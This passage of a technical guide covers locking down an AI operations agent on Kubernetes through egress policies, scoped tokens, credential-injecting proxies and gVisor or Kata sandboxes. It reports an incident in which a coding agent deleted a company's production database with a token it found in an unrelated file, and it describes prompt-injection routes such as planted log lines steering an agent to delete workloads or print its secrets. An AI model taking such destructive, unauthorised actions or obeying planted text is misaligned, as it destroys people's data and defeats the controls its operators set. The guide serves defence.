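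Cloud machines can usually fetch temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. A pod that reaches this address may get the node's credentials, which often cover far more than the pod needs. The default-deny policy should block the address because it isn't on the allowed list, but an engineer who later allows "all outside addresses" would unblock it. On EKS, administrators can keep it blocked with a cluster-wide deny rule that no namespace policy can override. Some clouds answer metadata requests from a program on the node, where the exception that lets a pod reach its own node may apply, so it's worth testing the block from inside the agent's pod.

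### Destinations nobody listed

The builders of the diagnostic agent in InfoQ's account object that nobody can write a network policy covering everything the agent will need, because it decides what to query as it goes. One investigation may need only the log store, while another moves from network telemetry to security events to a map of how services connect.

The agent's unpredictable choices are less of a problem than they seem, because a list of possible destinations already exists. Each of the company's data sources requires a credential that somebody had to issue. If every source sits behind a tool server, the agent's own network policy stays the same whichever source it picks, because it always connects to the gateway. Each tool server then needs to reach only its own system.

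InfoQ's builders restrict egress. While the agent is on trial and can change nothing, its configuration allows it to connect only to data sources. When they permit it to make small repairs, they add the systems it may repair. A NetworkPolicy selects pods by the pods' own labels, so a company that copies this has to put a label for the phase in each Job's pod template, not just on the Job. A company could also label the pods by task, so that an agent investigating a slow checkout can reach different destinations from one investigating a failed backup. It should start a new pod for each phase instead of relabelling a running one, because whether a changed label affects open connections depends on the network plugin.

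Some needs are unforeseeable, such as looking up an obscure error message on the web. Podala Narasimha would send such traffic through an inspecting proxy and require a person's approval. For coding agents, NVIDIA similarly recommends allowing a short list of sites, asking the user about anything else, and enforcing a company-wide blocklist that users can't override. It recommends asking every time an agent connects to an unlisted site, because approving once and allowing repeats isn't adequate.

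Unlike network rules, a proxy can examine a request's full web address and contents. It has to decrypt encrypted traffic to do this, so it becomes another system that holds confidential data. If the proxy is the only outside destination the agent's policy allows, the agent can't bypass it. But a search query can still carry data out through the proxy, and a tired engineer may not notice a customer's address in one. I expect the checkout agent would lose little without web access, because its only repair is a restart.

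### Policies that look right and do nothing

If a cluster's network plugin doesn't support NetworkPolicy, the cluster accepts NetworkPolicy objects but doesn't enforce them. Most plugins also ignore policies for pods that use their node's network directly (the `hostNetwork` setting). An agent's pod created moments after a policy may start unprotected and stay that way until the plugin has processed the policy. Pods created after that are isolated from the start, so the administrator should create the policy well before the first agent runs.

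Red Hat's security engineers identified other mistakes while hardening a reference design for OpenShift. The most basic is to protect individual services without a default deny. In a demonstration, a rogue pod with an unfamiliar label could reach the secrets store, the security console and the internet, but not the database, which had its own ingress policy. Teams also tend to write ingress rules and forget egress. Each policy applies to only one namespace, so every namespace needs its own default deny, and any namespace without one stays open.

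A network policy can also fail because it allows the wrong port. On OpenShift, DNS uses port 5353, so a rule for the usual port 53 has no effect and pods can't resolve names. Yet Red Hat's own guide to securing OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows an OpenShift policy that allows port 53. The guide presents this policy, named `openclaw-default-deny-egress`, as a way to stop a hijacked agent from sending data to unknown addresses. More seriously, the policy as printed allows port 443 to any destination, so the agent can upload data to any website that uses HTTPS.

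Red Hat also warns about Helm, a tool that generates Kubernetes objects from templates. It reports that if a setting arrives as the text `"true"` instead of a boolean, the template silently omits the network policy. This explanation looks doubtful, because Helm's template language treats any non-empty text as true, so even the text `"false"` would switch the policy on. Red Hat's advice to check that the policy exists in the cluster is still good.

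Red Hat recommends testing on a live cluster and has published instructions for an AI agent that does this. In its demonstration, the agent drafted five network policies for a login service, applied them, and recorded nine checks, all of which passed. The pods were running, the login pages responded, a lookup worked, and the logs showed no new errors. All nine checks confirmed only that permitted traffic still flowed, so they would also have passed on a cluster that ignored the policies.

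An engineer can test the checkout agent's network restrictions from its pod by trying to look up an unlisted name and to connect to an unlisted website, the API server, the metadata address and checkout's database. All of these attempts should fail. NetworkPolicy can't log blocked connections, but some plugins and managed services can, and this logging is worth turning on. An agent with a fixed list of destinations has little reason to try anything else, so a blocked attempt may be the first sign that somebody has hijacked it.

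## Keeping credentials away from the agent

Network rules can keep the agent's pod from reaching the API server, but they can't stop a copied token from working on another machine. A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity, such as a token, a password or an API key, and most services accept it from anyone who sends it. Credential isolation lets the agent trigger authenticated requests without holding the credential.

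### The token that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

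Nobody had given the agent that token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He calls every Railway token "effectively root". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account, and Railway hadn't made the choice of scope obvious.

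Both have a point. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have protected the production data. But the script tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and none is limited to managing domains. The only option with finer permissions is for third-party applications.

Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did in its dashboard. PocketOS wasn't running an operations agent, and neither account mentions Kubernetes, but the same mistake is easy to make in a cluster. Backups don't protect a database from anyone who gets a credential that can delete both.

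### Lifetime, permission, holder and authority

The PocketOS token was long-lived, permitted nearly everything, was stored in a file the agent could read, and carried the account owner's authority. Improving one of these properties does not change the others.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws, since repaired, in a software kit for running agents' code on AWS. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust ran commands inside the sandbox and read the temporary credentials there. Until they expired, those credentials allowed whatever the company had granted to that workload, which could include access to other AWS services.

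Restricting what a credential allows can limit the harm if it leaks. In a study covered by Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), researchers at Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in container images and published the images. Bots emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts behind the keys, but nobody used a key with restricted permissions to run a model.

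An agent can use a credential without holding the secret itself. Docker describes an example in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines. A developer's SSH keys, which open connections to servers and code repositories, stay on the developer's computer, but programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. This lets the agent sign in with the keys, subject to the sandbox's network policy.

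A credential's authority is determined by whose rights the service applies when it receives the credential. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* describes a case in which only the authority changed. An attacker could create a token on Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, then convert the account into an organization and name someone else as its owner. Docker Hub would reassign the token to the new owner without that person's consent, so the attacker could use the same secret with the victim's rights. Docker fixed this within four hours of a report in September and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

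### Tokens for one recipient

Kubernetes can issue a pod a token that is valid for only one recipient and expires after a set time. Its documentation calls this a projected token, because it appears in the pod as a file. The pod below gets a token for the tool gateway but none for the API server.

```
spec:
  serviceAccountName: checkout-agent
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: agent
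    image: registry.example/checkout-agent
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: gateway-token, mountPath: /var/run/gateway, readOnly: true}
  volumes:
  - name: gateway-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          audience: tool-gateway
          expirationSeconds: 600
          path: token
```

The token goes through these steps:

1. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each node, asks the API server for a token with the audience `tool-gateway` and a lifetime of 600 seconds, the shortest that Kubernetes allows.
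2. The API server signs a token that contains the service account's name, the audience, the expiry time, and the pod's name and unique ID.
3. The kubelet writes it to the file and replaces it once 80% of its lifetime has passed.
4. The agent's software sends the current token with each call to the gateway.
5. The gateway asks the API server whether the token is valid for `tool-gateway`. The API server checks the signature, the expiry time, the audience and whether the pod still exists.

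The API server rejects this token because the token's audience doesn't include the API server. A thief could use the token only at the gateway, and only until the token expires or Kubernetes deletes the pod. If the gateway's network policy admits only the agents' pods, the thief also has to be inside one of them. A gateway can check the token's signature itself, which is faster, but it will then accept the token until it expires, even if the pod has been deleted.

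Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` stops Kubernetes from adding the API server token that it otherwise puts in every pod. The kubelet requests a token that lasts about an hour, but by default the API server makes it valid for up to a year so that old programs that read the file only once keep working. The token still stops working after Kubernetes deletes the pod. This keeps its life short for the agent InfoQ describes, whose example Job ends after at most 15 minutes, but a token can stay valid for months if an agent's pod runs that long.

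Even a credential that expires after ten minutes can give an attacker enough time to use it. In the first round of the Stony Brook study, the median time before someone used a leaked AWS key was 51 seconds, and bots had used 93% of the keys within five minutes. A short lifetime mostly helps when a secret is found later, in an old log or container image.

### Exchanging a token for cloud credentials

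Some tools need access to a cloud service. Suppose checkout's logs are in AWS, and a tool server called `log-reader` fetches them for the agent. The company could store a permanent AWS key in the cluster, but the tool server can also trade its Kubernetes token for a temporary one:

1. An administrator tells AWS to trust tokens that this cluster signs, and writes a rule that only the service account `log-reader` may use the role `read-checkout-logs`.
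2. Kubernetes gives the tool server a projected token with AWS's token service as its audience.
3. The tool server sends the token to that service.
4. The service checks the signature against the cluster's public keys, then checks the audience, the expiry time and the account's name.
5. It returns credentials for the role, by default for one hour.

The company no longer has a permanent key that could leak. Google's and Microsoft's clouds offer similar exchanges. The rule in the first step has to name the service account. If it checks only which cluster signed the token, every program in that cluster can take the role.

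The AWS credentials don't depend on the pod. If Kubernetes deletes the pod a minute after the exchange, they keep working for the remaining 59 minutes, because AWS never learns of the deletion. Lifetimes also add up. A thief who copies a fresh ten-minute token can exchange it just before it expires and then has another hour:

longest exposure = token lifetime + credential lifetime = 10 + 60 = 70 minutes

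BeyondTrust recommends giving the agent's code no cloud role if it doesn't need one. The checkout agent's own pod doesn't need one, because `log-reader` does the fetching.

### A vault and the identity it sees

Not every system accepts Kubernetes tokens. Databases usually require a password, and monitoring products an API key. A vault is a server that stores such secrets, or creates them on request, and records who obtained them. For a database, the vault can create a new user for each task, return its password with an expiry time, and delete the user then. If an outside service has no way to create keys on demand, the vault can only return a stored one.

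InfoQ's diagnostic agent gets its credentials from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets manager. Each investigation's Job signs in to Vault with its service account token. Vault keeps the secrets for each domain, such as network monitoring or logs, under a separate path with its own audit trail. The agent's code requests the same secrets at every stage of its trial period, but Vault denies requests for repair secrets, such as the credential for restarting a pod, until the company has approved the repair stage. An engineer can therefore extend the agent's access without changing its code.

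Some of the credentials must stay valid after the Job completes, although the builders write that they become invalid then. The paths in the builders' published policy look like those of Vault's key-value store, which returns fixed values, and they describe replacing a model provider's key by updating Vault so that the next Job gets the new one. Vault can stop returning such a key, but a copy works until somebody replaces the key at the provider.

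All investigations share one Vault role. The builders considered giving each one a separate identity but decided that the marginal gain in security did not justify the extra administration, since each Job was short and isolated. If they started again, they would issue one identity per investigation, because they want to know after an incident which credentials Vault created for which investigation. They now think automation makes the extra work manageable.

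Suppose three investigations are running at once, and one reads a credential it had no reason to use. If they share a role, Vault's log shows only that the diagnostic agent read it, and an engineer has to compare timestamps to find out which run it was. Giving each run its own identity lets the engineer identify the run from the log and cancel its access without stopping the other two. A projected token already contains much of the necessary information, including the pod's name and ID, but the company would have to configure Vault to record them.

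With either choice, the agent still holds the secrets, because Vault delivers them into its container. In the InfoQ system, that container has credentials for four or five domains at once, and the system's builders acknowledge that an attacker who takes it over gains access to the entire operational stack. An attacker could achieve much the same effect by planting a log line that gets the agent to print its own settings.

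### Attaching the secret outside the agent

LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* puts the alternative well: an agent needs a credential's effect and doesn't need to possess it. A proxy outside the sandbox can supply that effect. Agenta's *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes* describes a typical design, which replaced ordinary environment variables that any program in the sandbox could read:

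1. The system stores the real key outside the sandbox, together with the one hostname where it is valid.
2. The sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder in its place.
3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy swaps in the real key as the request leaves for the approved host.

If someone tricks the agent into printing its key, it prints only the placeholder. Docker Sandboxes works similarly, although Docker notes that only one of its two proxies adds credentials. A request sent through the other proxy arrives without a valid key and fails, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose the real key.

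Red Hat uses OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA, for the same purpose. Stevens (2026), in *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes*, quotes Red Hat's Jessica Forrester as saying "your agent doesn't ever get any real keys to anything". OpenShell masks a key on its way into the sandbox and restores it on the way out. NVIDIA claims only that the agent never has the real key for its calls to a model. For other services, such as GitHub, NVIDIA says that OpenShell places environment variables in the sandbox. These may well contain only masked values, as Forrester's description implies, but a company should check the variables in its own sandbox before relying on that.

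A proxy that adds a key to whatever the agent sends will also add it to a harmful request. Suppose the checkout agent can reach the payment provider through such a proxy in order to see whether payments are failing. A hijacked agent could use the same route to issue refunds if the key permits them. If *P* is the set of requests the key permits and *Q* is the set the proxy forwards, the agent can make any request in

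*P* ∩ *Q*

A proxy that checks only the hostname forwards every request to that host, so *Q* doesn't distinguish a status query from a refund. The attacker still can't take the key and use it after the sandbox is gone, and the company can log or block each use.

A tool server reduces *Q* much further because it writes the request itself. For example, the agent supplies an order number and the server requests that order's payment status from the provider, so the agent has no way to request a refund. Replies can expose the real key to the agent if an approved service has a test page that repeats a request's headers, so a proxy should either block such pages or remove the key from replies.

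For the checkout agent, the result could look like this:

| Credential | Lifetime | What it permits | Holder | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token for the gateway | 10 minutes, renewed | Calls to the agent's tools | Agent's pod | The agent's |
| Token for the API server | 1 hour, renewed | Patching checkout, within the restart-only policy | Restart tool server | The tool server's |
| AWS credentials | 1 hour | Reading checkout's logs | Log tool server | The AWS role's |
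| Model provider's key | Until somebody replaces it | Calls to the model | Gateway | The company's account |

The restart-only policy then has to match the tool server's account.

### How keys could leave Docker Sandboxes

Docker says that credential values never enter the sandbox's virtual machine. In November, Endor Labs published *CVE-2026-136998*, in which the security researcher Peyton Kennedy described a flaw that exposed them anyway. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can get from third parties. Among other things, a kit determines which destinations should receive a credential.

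The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes enforced developers' approvals. When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, the software recorded the service and the approved destinations. Later it checked only that an approval for the service existed, without checking the destination. An updated kit could therefore name a different destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking again. The policy log showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key.

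The virtual machine was not breached, and the key never entered the sandbox, as Docker had stated. But the key went directly from the developer's computer to the wrong server. Credential isolation therefore depends on who can change the proxy's list of destinations. In a cluster, the equivalent of that list is the gateway's configuration, which the agent and its tool suppliers shouldn't be able to edit.

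Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key on his own machine, and there were no reports of attacks. It affected versions from 0.43.0, released in September, until version 0.55.0 fixed it on 30 November. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the code, though he tested only the one for Anthropic. According to PCQuest, the new version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials. Kennedy scores the flaw 8.2 (high) under version 3.1 of CVSS, a standard ten-point severity scale. Under the newer version 4.0, he scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, both medium. The two 4.0 scores differ in whether they include harm to the account behind a stolen key.

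The damage from a stolen key would have depended on its permissions. By default, every sandbox on the machine can use a stored secret, and a typical developer's GitHub token grants write access to that developer's repositories. A company can test for this kind of fault by approving one destination for a dummy key, changing the configuration to another, and confirming that the proxy refuses.

### Acting for a user

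In all these designs, the tool server acts with its own permissions, whoever is asking. If its account can read Secrets, the support employee who asks for the payment key may still get it, even if the server's token is hidden from the agent. This is known as the confused deputy problem.

The remedy is to pass the user's identity along and let it reduce what the agent can do. If *A* is the set of actions the company allows the agent and *U* is the set it allows the user, the agent acting for that user should be able to do only

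*A* ∩ *U*

RFC 8693, an internet standard for token exchange, provides a way to carry both identities:

1. The user signs in to the chat application, which receives a token that names the user.
2. The gateway sends this token to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, along with the agent's own token and the name of the tool server it wants to call.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this user.
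4. It issues a new short-lived token for that tool server.

For an engineer who asks for a restart, the new token might contain:

```
sub:   engineer@shop.example
act:   {sub: checkout-agent}
aud:   kubernetes-tools
scope: restart-checkout
```

The `sub` field names the user and `act` names the program acting for that user. The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the user, so the recipient can't detect that an agent is involved. The standard doesn't require the intersection in either case, so the company has to write that rule into the authorization server or the tool server. The user's name also has to come from the sign-in, because planted text can change it if the model fills it in as an argument.

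Kubernetes has its own form of impersonation, in which the tool server sends its usual token and adds a header that names the user. The tool server also has to list the user's groups, or the request won't have the permissions that come from them. The API server checks that the tool server's account has the `impersonate` permission for that user, then evaluates the rest of the request as if the user had sent it. The audit log records both the tool server's account and the user.

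This stops the support employee, but it applies only *U*. When an engineer with broad rights asks why checkout is slow, a planted log line can lead the agent to delete the Deployment, and the API server will accept the request as the engineer's. An admission policy that matches the tool server's account won't apply, because the request now carries the engineer's name.

To get the intersection, the gateway can check the agent's policy before the tool server impersonates anyone. The tool server can also check with the API server whether the agent's own account could make the request, and continue only if it could. Kubernetes 1.35 introduced an early-stage feature that limits which actions an account may take while impersonating someone, which would move this check into the API server.

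The table compares the three rules, on the assumption that somebody has carelessly let the agent's tools read Secrets.

| Request | Agent's rights only | User's rights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support employee asks for the payment key | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Engineer asks for a diagnosis; a log line asks to delete checkout | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Engineer asks to restart checkout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
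| Engineer asks for a diagnosis; a log line asks to restart checkout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows a limit of the method. The agent and the engineer are both allowed to restart checkout, so the check passes even though the engineer never asked for a restart. The agent's memory is another gap. If the agent looks up something confidential for an engineer and keeps a note of it, the support employee may later get the answer from that note without any request to the cluster. Notes therefore need to be separated by user, just as requests are.

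An alert usually starts the checkout agent, so there is no user whose rights could limit the agent's own. The agent shouldn't use the on-call engineer's identity, because the audit log would then show the engineer requesting work they never asked for. It has to run with its own permissions. A customer can trigger the alert by sending enough malformed orders, so the company should grant the agent only permissions for actions it would accept a stranger triggering.

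## Sandboxes for the code an agent runs

A sandbox limits what code can do to the machine it runs on, while permissions, admission policies and credential isolation limit what a valid request can do to the cluster.

Access controls and sandboxes can't replace each other. If the checkout agent runs in a perfect sandbox but has a token that can delete Deployments, it can send a delete request over an ordinary network connection. The API server will accept the request and delete checkout's Deployment, even though no code has left the sandbox. If the agent has no permissions but runs a script that exploits a flaw in the node's kernel, RBAC can't block the exploit because it involves no API request, and the attacker can read the Secrets of every pod on that node.

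Running each workload in its own small virtual machine blocks only the route across the cluster that goes through the node. A hijacked agent with a usable token and a network connection doesn't need that route. Publicity for sandboxes tends to obscure this limit. For example, OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026) says that this isolation means a hijacked agent can't "move laterally across a cluster".

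### Why an operations agent runs code

The diagnostic agent that InfoQ describes may process 200,000 or more log entries in a complex investigation. Its builders say the model receives at most 150,000 tokens (a token here is a word or part of one) in such an investigation. That is less than one token per log entry, so code has to read most of the logs.

Some of that code can be a fixed tool, such as one that counts errors per minute. But in the memory-leak case, the agent might need to fit a trend to each pod's memory use and find which release changed the slope. No team will write a tool for every such question in advance, so it helps to let the agent write a short script.

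That script shouldn't run in the agent's own pod. If it shares the agent's container, it can usually read the token for the tool gateway and the whole investigation so far, and it may be able to change the agent's software. With the token, it can call the agent's tools without involving the model. The gateway's rules still apply, but its log will attribute the calls to the agent. In InfoQ's design, the script could also take the credentials that Vault delivers into the agent's container. Even a script that isn't malicious can use up the pod's memory and stop the agent during an incident.

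A safer arrangement treats running a script as another tool call:

1. The agent calls a tool such as `run_python` with the script and the name of a log extract.
2. The gateway checks the call and passes it to a tool server.
3. The tool server obtains a sandbox that has no credentials and no route to the network, and copies in the script and the extract.
4. The script runs, and the tool server returns what it printed.
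5. The tool server deletes the sandbox.

The sandbox does nothing about prompt injection, because the model still reads the printed result, which may include text that customers typed.

### Three kinds of boundary

A program must make a system call to a kernel to open a file or a network connection. The three boundaries differ mainly in which kernel handles that call.

The node's kernel handles system calls from ordinary containers. It gives each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections, and limits the container's memory and processor time. But every container on the node shares that kernel, so a flaw in how it handles a single system call may be enough for an attacker to take over the node. According to Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, the attacker can then list the other workloads, move between them and compromise the components that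 run the cluster. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but InfoQ's *Open-Source Agent Sandbox Enables Secure Deployment of AI Agents on Kubernetes* (2025) also lists access to the node among the risks of running untrusted code directly in a cluster.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. When a script opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles as much of it as it can. If it needs something from the node, it makes a call of its own from a much shorter list. An attacker therefore has to take over gVisor's kernel first, and then find a flaw in the node's kernel that the short list can still reach. Some programs that rely on unusual Linux features don't work under gVisor, because it doesn't reimplement everything.

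Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod and runs a complete Linux kernel inside it. The script's system calls go to that kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates the virtual machine's memory from the node's. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates devices such as its disk. Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* calls this the strongest boundary and recommends it for highly untrusted code. Cloud nodes are usually virtual machines themselves, so the provider has to support running one virtual machine inside another.

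| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the script | The node's | gVisor's own, an ordinary program | A separate Linux kernel in a virtual machine |
| What an attacker has to break | The node's kernel | gVisor's kernel, then the node's through a few calls | The inner kernel, then the hypervisor |
| What the node needs | Nothing extra | gVisor | Kata and hardware virtualization |
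| Example of `runtimeClassName` | Left out | `gvisor` | `kata-qemu` |

An administrator chooses between them with one field in the pod's specification, `runtimeClassName`. On most clusters, a pod without this field runs in an ordinary container, and no warning appears. The Kata guide suggests checking the runtime by printing the field from the running pod, but that only confirms which runtime somebody requested. Comparing the kernel version inside the sandbox with the node's is a better test, since identical versions suggest that the two share a kernel.

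### What the stronger boundaries cost

gVisor adds work to every system call. A script that opens thousands of small files will therefore slow down more than one that calculates a trend in memory. Under Kata, most system calls stay inside the virtual machine and cost little extra, but each machine needs memory for its own kernel and time to start.

Recent measurements are scarce, and most come from companies with something to sell. IT Brief New Zealand reports a 2026 test by Google, whose managed sandbox service uses gVisor. Google fitted 88 copies of the personal agent OpenClaw on one virtual machine, with broadly similar performance. That was 44% more than the comparison setup, which must therefore have held about 61. Google also reports that the cost per agent fell by more than 30%, but this follows from the first result, because when 44% more agents share one machine, each costs 1 ÷ 1.44,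 or 69%, of what it did before.

Google contrasts gVisor with running a full guest operating system for each workload, so the 44% may be a saving over heavier virtual machines. If so, it doesn't measure gVisor's overhead compared with ordinary containers. Personal agents also tend to spend much of their time waiting, so the test is a poor guide to a script that works through 200,000 log entries.

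The OpenInfra Foundation says Kata 4.0, released in July 2026, starts faster and takes up less space, but it gives no figures. The release makes a Rust runtime the default and deprecates the old Go one. The foundation says this change also improves memory safety, though the gain is probably modest because Go already prevents most memory errors.

A company can measure how much each runtime slows its agent's scripts by timing a few typical ones. An operations agent runs so few scripts that even a large slowdown may not matter.

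### The Agent Sandbox project

A company can use gVisor or Kata with ordinary pods. Agent Sandbox is an open-source project that makes large numbers of such pods easier to manage. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it in November as a subproject of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group that works on running applications. Red Hat (2026) has since released its own build and points out that the project suits any workload that needs isolation, such as notebook servers and build agents.

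Installing Agent Sandbox doesn't strengthen isolation by itself. Kubernetes' *Overview* explains that the project leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata. The basic example on the same page sets no `runtimeClassName`, so on most clusters it would create a Sandbox that runs an ordinary container.

The project adds four kinds of object:

- A Sandbox is a single pod with a fixed hostname and, if the company wants it, storage that survives restarts. The controller can pause it, resume it and delete it on a schedule.
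- A SandboxTemplate is a reusable description of a sandbox.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of sandboxes running before anyone needs them.
- A SandboxClaim asks for one sandbox, and the controller hands over one from the pool.

Permission to create a Sandbox gives more power than permission to create a claim. Anyone who can create a Sandbox writes the pod specification that the controller carries out, so they can do nearly everything that someone who can create pods can do, including mounting the Secrets in the namespace. A claim draws on a pool whose template an administrator wrote, so the caller has much less choice. The tool server behind `run_python` should therefore have permission to create claims but not Sandboxes.

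An operations agent should get a new sandbox with empty storage for each investigation. Storage that survives restarts is mostly a liability for this kind of agent, because a file that a hijacked script leaves behind can affect the next investigation. Such storage is useful for a coding agent, and Kubernetes presents it as a way for agents to return to the same files and installed packages in a later session.

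The project changed quickly in its first year. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026), written by one of its maintainers, covers the releases between version 0.1.1 in February and 0.4.3, which was out by 1 May. Less than three weeks later, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) described the project as a mature product with stable interfaces. That description was premature. According to Kubernetes' *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide*, version 1.0.0 removed the older `v1alpha1` interface, and clusters on 0.4 have to upgrade to 0.5 and convert their stored objects before moving to 1.0.

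By late November 2026, the installation instructions used version 1.0.2 as their example, and the API was still labelled `v1beta1`. The example in the Kata guide still used `v1alpha1`, so a cluster running 1.0 would reject it until someone updated that line.

### A policy that rejects unsafe sandboxes

Because a Sandbox can contain almost any pod specification, the project publishes an optional admission policy, Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*. It uses the same built-in mechanism as the restart-only policy and needs Kubernetes 1.30 or later. This sandbox for the checkout agent's scripts follows the policy's documented rules:

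```
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata: {name: checkout-analysis, namespace: agent-code}
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: python
        image: registry.example/python-analysis
        resources:
          limits: {memory: "512Mi", cpu: "500m"}
        securityContext:
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
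          runAsUser: 10001
          runAsNonRoot: true
      tolerations:
      - {effect: NoSchedule, key: sandbox.gke.io/runtime, operator: Equal, value: gvisor}
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      nodeSelector: {sandbox.gke.io/runtime: gvisor}
      hostNetwork: false
```

The node selector and the toleration send the sandbox to nodes that Google's managed Kubernetes reserves for gVisor. The security context stops the script from running as root and removes all Linux capabilities, the parts of root's power that the kernel can grant separately. The policy also forbids things this example doesn't do, such as mounting the node's directories, using its ports, accessing its processes, and changing kernel settings. It applies these rules to setup containers as well as the main one.

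| Change to the sandbox | Result |
|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName` left out | Refused |
| `kata-qemu` instead of `gvisor` | Refused |
| A privileged setup container | Refused |
| No memory limit | Refused |
| A projected token for the tool gateway | Refused |
| A Secret mounted as a file | No documented rule forbids it |

The policy rejects Kata, which the project supports, because the rule requires gVisor. The policy also requires Google's node labels, so a company that uses another provider or prefers Kata has to edit it.

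The checkout agent itself couldn't run in such a sandbox, because the policy bans projected tokens and the agent's pod needs one for the gateway. The policy works for a sandbox that only runs scripts, which is a good reason to keep the agent and its scripts in separate pods.

The gap in the last row matters more, because a sandbox in `production` could mount checkout's database password and still comply with every rule in the documentation. Putting sandboxes in a namespace with no Secrets, such as `agent-code` above, closes it without adding a rule.

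The documentation also overstates the protection gained by keeping a sandbox off the node's own network, which it says effectively blocks the cloud metadata service. Ordinary pods are also off the node's network and may still reach that service, so the sandbox also needs a network rule to block it.

The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so it has no effect on a pod or Job that somebody creates directly, or on a debugging container that an engineer adds to a running pod. If other accounts can create pods in `agent-code`, the company needs similar rules for pods.

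When the policy refuses a Sandbox that someone submitted directly, that person sees the reason. If they submit a claim instead, the API server accepts it but refuses the Sandbox that the controller then tries to create, and the error goes to the controller's log. The tool server may wait for a sandbox that is never created, so an administrator should test each template before an agent depends on it.

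The project's automated tests submit one sandbox that the policy should accept and 17 that each break one rule. An administrator who edits the policy should keep those tests. The documentation's manual example of a privileged setup container is less useful because it also lacks the node selector and toleration, so the API server would refuse it even if the rule about privileged containers didn't work.

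### Start-up times and one Job per investigation

The Kubernetes project estimates that a new pod for a sandbox takes about a second to start, which is noticeable when a person is waiting for an agent to respond. Warm pools are meant to remove this delay by starting pods in advance.

According to Royal and Hockin, who work for Google, its managed version can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations completed within 200 milliseconds. These are the vendor's figures, and they measure how quickly the controller hands over sandboxes that are already running. Kubernetes' *Performance Assessment* gives a lower figure for replacing them: a single pool can add only about 70 to 85 sandboxes per second over a sustained period. If *N* sandboxes are ready, claims arrive at rate *c* and the pool refills at rate *r*, the pool is empty after

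*N* ÷ (*c* − *r*)

A pool of 1,000 sandboxes that refills at 80 per second runs out in about 4.5 seconds if claims arrive at 300 per second. Sustaining Google's rate would require four or five pools, and the guide recommends using several once claims exceed about 30 per second. The project's main load test sets no runtime class by default, so it usually measures ordinary containers. Companies that run the test should set its runtime option.

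An operations agent that handles 20 alerts a day doesn't need any of this. InfoQ's builders create one Kubernetes Job for each investigation and report that a Job typically takes two to five seconds to schedule and start. Their investigations last between 90 seconds and 15 minutes, so the delay adds less than 6% to even the shortest. Starting a new pod for every script would add two and a half minutes to an investigation with thirty scripts, at five seconds each, so one sandbox per investigation is the better compromise.

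The builders began with a Deployment in which several investigations shared a pod. An investigation stuck in a long reasoning loop held on to resources the others needed, and if a model call timed out, the builders had to recover the whole process. They then switched to running each investigation in its own Job, so a failure affects only that investigation. Each Job starts from a fresh image, with no leftover files, and has its own log. The company's back end creates the Jobs through the Kubernetes API, so the builders didn't need to write a controller.

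A Job mainly keeps an accident in one investigation from affecting the others. The builders' sample specification sets no `runtimeClassName`, so on most clusters an attacker who took over one investigation would share a kernel with everything else on the node. Setting that field in the Job's pod template would isolate the Job with gVisor or Kata without requiring the Agent Sandbox project. Any code the model writes should still run in a second Job that has no credentials.

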